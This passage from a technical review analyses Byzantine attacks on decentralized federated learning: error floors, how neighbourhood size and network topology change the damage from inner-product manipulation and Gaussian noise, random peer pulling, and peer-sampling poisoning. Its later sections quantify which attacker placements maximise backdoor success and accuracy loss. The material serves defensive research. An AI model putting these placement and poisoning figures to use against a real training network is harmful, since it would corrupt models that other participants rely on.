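At a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, this is 200 times lower than the floor under a steady push, and it falls further as the learning rate decreases. This rough estimate ignores the information from honest nodes that clipping removes.

Similar data can remove the floor altogether. If all honest nodes draw from the same data, $\zeta^2$ is zero and so is the floor in He and colleagues' theorem. Different data need not matter either, if one model can fit everybody's examples. Every honest gradient is then zero at that model, and the differences between nodes disappear as training approaches it. He and colleagues mention this escape for large models. The 2026 paper makes it precise by assuming that the heterogeneity is at most $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. The floor in the loss is then

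$$\frac{\nu G^2}{\mu\,(1-\nu B^2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss and $\nu$ measures how far the aggregation rule can stray from the honest average. If $G$ is zero, so is the floor, provided that $\nu B^2$ is below 1.

A larger $B$ still reduces the share of attackers that training can tolerate, since no algorithm has a useful guarantee if their share exceeds $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is a half when $B$ is 0, a third when $B^2$ is 1 and a tenth when $B^2$ is 8.

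The coefficient $\nu$ also depends heavily on the aggregation rule. With 2 attackers among 20 participants, its proven value is 0.29 for a form of clipping, 1.3 for the trimmed mean and 5.1 for the geometric median. As the number of attackers falls to zero, the values for clipping and the trimmed mean also go to zero, but the value for the geometric median only falls to 4. The guarantee for the geometric median therefore allows a nonzero error floor even when everyone is honest, because the median of honest gradients can differ from their average.

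## How neighbourhood size changes the damage

In the theory, the error floor depends on the Byzantine weight and the spectral gap, and both depend on how many neighbours each node has. More neighbours reduce each attacker's weight and usually speed up mixing, but they also expose each honest node to more attackers. This trade-off differs between inner-product manipulation (IPM) and Gaussian noise, because averaging reduces random errors but not errors that share a direction.

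### One attacker in a larger average

Suppose a node averages its own model with those of its $k$ neighbours, giving each a weight of $1/(k+1)$, and one neighbour is Byzantine. If that neighbour applies IPM to the latest update, it reverses the node's step only when the attack scale $\varepsilon$ exceeds $k$, and shortens the step at smaller scales. If it instead adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its model, the error in each of the node's parameters has standard deviation $\sigma/(k+1)$.

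| Neighbours $k$ | Weight of each model | Scale that reverses the step | Step left at scale 1 | Noise in each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | Above 2 | 33% | 0.33$\sigma$ |
| 4 | 1/5 | Above 4 | 60% | 0.20$\sigma$ |
| 8 | 1/9 | Above 8 | 78% | 0.11$\sigma$ |

When a node takes a plain average, an attacker can make up for dilution by sending a larger vector. Larger vectors are easier to detect, but this helps only if the node checks for them.

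Extra links reduce the damage an attacker does to each neighbour but slightly increase the total. An attacker with $k$ neighbours has weight $1/(k+1)$ in each of their averages, so its total weight is $k/(k+1)$, which grows with $k$. To reverse the average step of the 15 honest nodes in a 16-node network, a single attacker needs a scale above 21.5 on the ring, 17.75 on the torus and 15 on the complete graph.

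### A constant share of attackers

A larger neighbourhood reduces the damage from IPM only if attackers make up a smaller proportion of it. A plain average multiplies the step by $1-\delta(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine weight, and this factor doesn't depend on the neighbourhood size $k$.

Independent noise behaves differently. The node has $\delta(k+1)$ attackers, and each contributes noise of expected squared length $\sigma^2 d/(k+1)^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The total is

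$$\delta(k+1)\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{(k+1)^2}=\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2 d}{k+1},$$

which falls as $k$ grows. Colluding attackers can prevent this by agreeing on one random vector, for example by sharing the seed of their random number generator. The expected squared length is then $\delta^2\sigma^2 d$ for any $k$.

The next table applies these formulas to a node that places a fifth of its weight on attackers. It also includes the median, assuming honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$.

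| Rule and attack | $k=4$, 1 attacker | $k=24$, 5 attackers | $k=99$, 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, IPM at scale 1: step left | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain mean, independent noise: error per parameter | 0.20$\sigma$ | 0.09$\sigma$ | 0.04$\sigma$ |
| Plain mean, identical noise: error per parameter | 0.20$\sigma$ | 0.20$\sigma$ | 0.20$\sigma$ |
| Median, IPM at a large scale: average shift | 0.30$s$ | 0.31$s$ | 0.32$s$ |
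| Median, large independent noise: typical shift | 0.30$s$ | 0.14$s$ | 0.07$s$ |

Large Gaussian noise values land above or below the honest values at random. With 20 attackers, they split about evenly, so the median hardly moves. Under inner-product manipulation (IPM), the attackers' values all land on the same side, so the median moves more.

### The chance of meeting too many attackers

A constant share is only an average, and small neighbourhoods can deviate a long way from it. Suppose 6 of 30 nodes are Byzantine, and an honest node picks $k$ of the other 29 at random. The probability that it picks exactly $j$ attackers is

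$$\frac{\binom{6}{j}\binom{23}{k-j}}{\binom{29}{k}}.$$

With $k=3$, the node can pick 3,654 different groups of three. Of these, 345 contain two attackers and 20 contain three, so the node picks at least two attackers about 10% of the time. At least half of the four models it combines, including its own, are then Byzantine, so there is no honest majority. With $k=15$, the node combines 16 models, of which at most six can be Byzantine, so honest models are always the majority.

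| Peers picked | At least one attacker | No honest majority | Expected cases for 24 honest nodes over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 10.0% | 480 |
| 6 | 79% | 0.83% | 40 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.04% | 2 |
| 15 | 99% | 0% | 0 |

As a node's number of peers grows, it becomes almost certain to meet an attacker, but it can no longer meet too many, which matters more for a robust rule. A plain average gains nothing from an honest majority, and its expected Byzantine weight rises slightly, from 0.155 with three peers to 0.194 with 15, because the node's own model counts for less.

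Whether nodes keep the same neighbours also matters. If the 24 honest nodes each picked three peers once and kept them, two or three of those nodes would lack an honest majority throughout training. If they picked new peers every round, each node would lack an honest majority in about 20 of 200 rounds.

### Pulling models from random peers

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) uses this idea in an algorithm called Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning. In each round, every honest node takes a training step with momentum, requests the models of $k$ randomly chosen nodes, and combines them with its own. In the experiments, the nodes combined models using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean.

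Nodes request models because attackers could otherwise flood them. In the 30-node example, if each honest node instead sent its model to three random others, an honest node would receive 2.4 honest models per round on average, while all six attackers could send it a model every round. When nodes request models, they receive an attacker's model only if they happen to pick that attacker, although attackers can still slow training by answering late.

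The robust rule has to be ready for the worst sample. Let $\hat q$ be the largest number of attackers that any honest node picks in any round. The effective adversarial fraction is $\hat q/(k+1)$, and it has to stay below one half. El Mrini and colleagues proved that a $k$ that grows with the logarithm of the network's size is enough. For $q$ attackers among $n$ nodes, $h$ honest nodes, $T$ rounds and a desired probability $p$, their condition is

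$$k\;\ge\;\left\lceil\max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-q/n)^2},\,\frac{3}{q/n}\right\}\ln\frac{4Th}{1-p}\right\rceil+2.$$

With 10% attackers, 200 rounds and $p$ = 99%, this requires 476 peers for 100 nodes and 683 for 100,000. That number grows slowly with network size, but a network of 100 nodes can't meet it. El Mrini and colleagues therefore choose $k$ by simulation. They draw the number of attackers for every honest node and round, record the maximum, and pick the smallest $k$ that keeps the fraction of attackers below a chosen limit.

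In the largest simulation, 10,000 of 100,000 nodes were Byzantine, and drawing 30 peers per round preserved an honest majority for every honest node through 200 rounds. The paper gives the number of honest nodes as 80,000, but it should be 90,000. A direct calculation broadly agrees with the result. The chance of drawing 16 or more attackers is about four in a billion, and honest nodes make 18 million draws over the 200 rounds, so the chance that any of them ever loses its honest majority is about 6%. If the attackers chose the worst positions, a node with fixed neighbours would need at least 20,001 nodes in its neighbourhood to be sure of an honest majority.

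El Mrini and colleagues also trained models against IPM, sign flipping and A Little Is Enough (ALIE). The attackers saw the honest models each victim received, knew the victim's aggregation rule, and could send each victim a different message.

| Data | Nodes | Attackers | Peers pulled | Effective adversarial fraction | Accuracy against the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7/16 = 0.44 | Very high |
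| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6/16 = 0.38 | Very high |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3/7 = 0.43 | Close to 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 19 (all) | 3/20 = 0.15 | About the same as with 6 |

On CIFAR-10, pulling from six peers instead of all 19 cut the number of messages by two thirds without a visible loss of accuracy. Each result comes from two or three runs.

Guarding against the worst sample of neighbours means discarding most of the values. In the 100-node test, a node picks 1.5 attackers on average and seven only about once in 25,000 times, yet the trimmed mean must drop the seven largest and seven smallest of 16 values in every round, which leaves two. The mixing step beforehand limits the information lost, because the two remaining values are already averages of several models.

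El Mrini and colleagues write that robust rules fail in this setting with more than 10 attackers, because the effective fraction exceeds one half. That limit is probably too cautious. With 11 attackers, the chance that some honest node picks eight or more of them at least once in 200 rounds is about 9%, and it would most likely happen to only one node in one round.

Their convergence guarantee covers much less than the experiments. It requires $\kappa + 1/\hat h < 1/6$, where $\hat h = k+1-\hat q$ is the smallest number of honest models in a sample. The constant $\kappa$ bounds the rule's squared error as a multiple of the honest models' variance. Suppose nine of 16 one-number models are 0 and seven are 1. If the nine zeros are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. If instead the seven ones and two of the zeros are honest, the rule still returns 0, but the honest average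 is 7/9 and the variance is 14/81. The squared error is then 49/81, or 3.5 times the variance, so $\kappa$ is at least 3.5 and the condition fails.

By the same argument, a rule can meet the condition only if the effective fraction is below 1/8. The fraction is above 1/8 in every training run in the table.

Their bound on the squared gradient length has a floor of order

$$\frac{\hat q+1}{k+1}\,\zeta^2,$$

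where $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity of the honest nodes' data. The extra 1 means that some error remains even without attackers, because each node averages a different sample. In the CIFAR-10 test, the fraction is 4/7 with six peers and 1/5 with all 19, so the bound would favour contacting everyone by almost three to one. The images were spread fairly evenly across nodes, which makes $\zeta^2$ small and probably explains why accuracy didn't differ.

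El Mrini and colleagues compared random pulling with fixed networks under ALIE and the dissensus attack, which pushes honest neighbours apart, but not under IPM. They ran CS+, ClippedGossip and a sparse version of nearest-neighbour averaging on random connected graphs that carried as many messages as random pulling. Random pulling was more accurate on MNIST, especially with few neighbours, and its worst node consistently did better than the other methods' worst nodes.

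This fits the earlier calculation, because when peers change, no node is stuck with an unlucky set of neighbours. The fixed graphs may also have violated the conditions that the other methods need, because nothing guaranteed that the honest nodes were well connected to one another. Earlier studies built the honest network first and then attached the attackers. El Mrini and colleagues consider their own construction more realistic, which seems fair for a network that anyone may join. They acknowledge that fixed-graph methods suit networks in which many nodes can't reach each other directly. Their own method assumes that any node can contact any other equally easily.

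### When the sample is not random

All these probabilities assume that attackers can't influence whom a node picks. In a group of 30 known participants, everyone can use the same membership list. In a large open network, nodes usually learn about each other through a peer-sampling protocol, which gives each node a short, changing list of contacts. Attackers can try to fill those lists with their own names.

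According to *AUPE* (2026), this works even against BRAHMS, a protocol designed to resist it. When 24% of the nodes were Byzantine, they filled 71% of the places on honest nodes' lists, and at 28% they filled 80%. A node that pulled 15 models from a list that was 71% Byzantine would receive about 11 from attackers, so no rule that relies on an honest majority could protect it. Both *AUPE* and *Hopper* (2026) extend BRAHMS to reduce this bias, and *Hopper* lists decentralized learning among the applications that depend on such protocols. In one of *Hopper*'s tests, the attackers behaved correctly for 10,000 rounds before attacking. A protocol that judges nodes by their whole history would be slow to notice the change.

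### Many neighbours but slow mixing

Adding neighbours also usually raises the spectral gap, which matters more than dilution in the theory. In He and colleagues' bound for ClippedGossip, the floor is proportional to $\delta/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the spectral gap of the honest nodes. The next table gives this ratio for one attacker among 16 nodes.

| Network | $k$ | Byzantine weight $\delta$ next to the attacker | Honest spectral gap $\gamma$ | $\delta/\gamma^2$ |
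|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.33 | 0.015 | 1,600 |
| Torus | 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The ratio falls by a factor of almost 900 from the ring to the torus. The lower Byzantine weight accounts for a factor of 1.7, and faster mixing for a factor of more than 500. The constants in this bound are very loose, so the real difference in accuracy is surely much smaller.

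A large neighbourhood doesn't guarantee fast mixing. Suppose 16 nodes form two groups of eight, every node exchanges models with its whole group, and one link joins the groups. Each node has at least seven neighbours, but the spectral gap is only 0.023, compared with 0.05 for the ring, where each node has two. Reducing the distance from the mean tenfold takes about 100 averaging steps, compared with 45 on the ring and 5 on the torus.

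If an ordinary member of one group is Byzantine, its scale has to exceed 7 to reverse a neighbour's step, so each node is well protected against IPM. But if the attacker sits at one end of the joining link, the honest nodes split into two groups that can't communicate, and larger groups wouldn't prevent this. The breakdown theorem of Gaucher and colleagues is a general version of this result.

Nodes with few neighbours can also mix quickly if those neighbours change. When each of 30 honest nodes averages its own model with those of three random peers, the typical distance from the mean falls to 47% of its previous value in one round, comparable to a spectral gap of 0.53. A fixed 5 by 6 torus has a gap of only 0.20, even with four neighbours per node. Random pulling therefore mixes faster with fewer messages, a benefit separate from its effect on the attackers' share.

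Raynal and colleagues tested the effect of connectivity with eight honest users and one attacker, using plain averaging and the dissensus attack. They compared a ring of all the users, a network that linked each honest user to four other honest users, and one that linked all honest users to one another. The attacker had the same number of neighbours in each. The consensus distance was highest on the ring and lowest when all honest users were linked.

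They attribute this to the attacker's smaller share of each average. That explanation is doubtful if they used the attack as He and colleagues define it, because the attacker then scales its message to make up for its smaller weight. At strength 1, a victim keeps its own model whether it has two neighbours or eight. The other honest users agree much faster when they have more links. Their models would be closer together even without an attacker, so the consensus distance overstates how much the extra links protect against the attack.

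Fast mixing can even help an attacker. In another test, Raynal and colleagues drove every ClippedGossip user's model towards all zeros, and this took less time on a nine-node torus than on a dumbbell network. The attacker had four neighbours on the torus instead of two, and those neighbours averaged fewer models. Once the attacker had overwritten its neighbours' models, the neighbours passed the damage on.

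Gaucher and colleagues varied connectivity in the most detail, and their attacks included IPM. They built random networks of 20 honest nodes, linking each pair with a probability that ranged from about 0.25 to 1. They gave every honest node four Byzantine neighbours, though their table of settings lists three. In the sparsest networks, an honest node has about five honest neighbours, and 45% of its neighbours are Byzantine. When all honest nodes are linked, each has 19 honest neighbours, and the Byzantine share falls to 17%. Adding links therefore dilutes the Byzantine neighbours and improves mixing at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

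Gaucher and colleagues plot their results against algebraic connectivity, which is $\mu_2$ in the breakdown theorem. With four Byzantine neighbours, no algorithm has a guarantee based on $\mu_2$ when $\mu_2$ is 8 or less, and CS+ has one only when $\mu_2$ is above 16. The complete honest network has a $\mu_2$ of 20, so even CS+ has a guarantee only for the densest networks in the test. They name connectivity as the main limit on robustness in their experiments, but they don't give a separate result for IPM on the random networks in the text. The MNIST runs used a single random seed.

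### Attackers at well-connected nodes

Average neighbourhood size is a poor summary of a network in which a few hubs have most of the links. Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024), in *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, trained 128 nodes on handwritten digits. Attackers replaced their models with random numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and honest nodes aggregated models with Krum or the geometric median.

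In one kind of network, each new node linked to ten existing nodes and favoured those with many links, which creates hubs. Krum's accuracy fell from 95% to 87% when 30% of the nodes, chosen at random, were Byzantine, and to 12% when 60% were. Bhattacharya and colleagues then made the best-connected nodes Byzantine instead.

| Best-connected nodes that are Byzantine | Estimated Byzantine share of an honest node's neighbours | Krum | Geometric median |
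|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 95% | 97% |
| 15% | 39% | 89% | 89% |
| 25% | 50% | 5% | 15% |

The estimates in the second column come from the standard theory of such networks. When a network grows this way, the best-connected fraction $f$ of the nodes makes up about $\sqrt f$ of an honest node's neighbours. The best-connected quarter of the nodes therefore makes up about half of an average neighbourhood, the share at which both rules collapsed. When attackers controlled the hubs, neither rule could stop a kind of noise that is otherwise easy to detect.

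Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested small-world networks, in which they made one end of every randomly redirected link Byzantine. With 27% of the nodes Byzantine, accuracy was 78% for Krum and 80% for the geometric median, although the paper's discussion gives accuracy above 90% for the same case. Changing the number of redirected links changed both the network and the number of attackers, so this test can't isolate the effect of the attackers' position.

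Gabrielli and Tolomei controlled for neighbourhood size by testing a repeated Gaussian vector on six kinds of network whose nodes had four to five neighbours on average. Randomly placed attackers lowered honest nodes' accuracy by 13.1 to 19.8 percentage points, depending on the network. Attackers in the most damaging positions lowered it by 20.5 to 21.3 points on all six. Networks with similar average numbers of neighbours can therefore lose quite different amounts of accuracy to randomly placed attackers and still be about equally vulnerable to attackers who choose their positions.

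The attackers' positions mattered more for a backdoor attack triggered by a small white square. In the network with hubs, honest nodes misclassified 19.7% of the images with the square when the attackers were placed at random, 49.6% when they were at the best-connected nodes, and 59.5% when they were in the positions chosen by Gabrielli and Tolomei.

Robust aggregation didn't remove the effect. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier test of BALANCE, an aggregation rule that filters out dissimilar models. The test had 20 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, and they changed only which nodes were Byzantine.

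| Network | Backdoor success, original positions | Backdoor success, chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

Every node on the ring has two neighbours, so the increase there must come from how the attackers are spread out, not from corrupting better-connected nodes. The steady Gaussian push also did more damage from the chosen positions, and the loss of accuracy kept growing over 300 rounds.

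### No test covers both attacks

No published experiment varies the number of neighbours under both IPM and Gaussian noise, though some studies cover part of the question.

| Study | What varies | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| El Mrini and colleagues, random peers | Peers pulled per round | IPM, sign flipping, ALIE |
| El Mrini and colleagues, fixed graphs | Links in the network | ALIE, dissensus |
| Raynal and colleagues | Links between honest users | Dissensus |
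| Gaucher and colleagues | Links between honest nodes | IPM, ALIE, dissensus, spectral heterogeneity |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Number and positions of attackers | Gaussian noise |
| Gabrielli and Tolomei | Positions of attackers, kind of network | One repeated Gaussian vector, backdoor |
| Sinha and colleagues | Data and attack, with 66 stored models per node | Gaussian noise, change to a single parameter |

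Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues tested both IPM and Gaussian noise without a server, but only with eight neighbours per node. The prediction that larger neighbourhoods help more against independent noise than against IPM is therefore based only on calculation. Anyone testing it would have to specify whether the number of attackers or their share stays fixed as $k$ grows, because both attacks weaken at each node if the number is fixed, but only independent noise does if the share is fixed.
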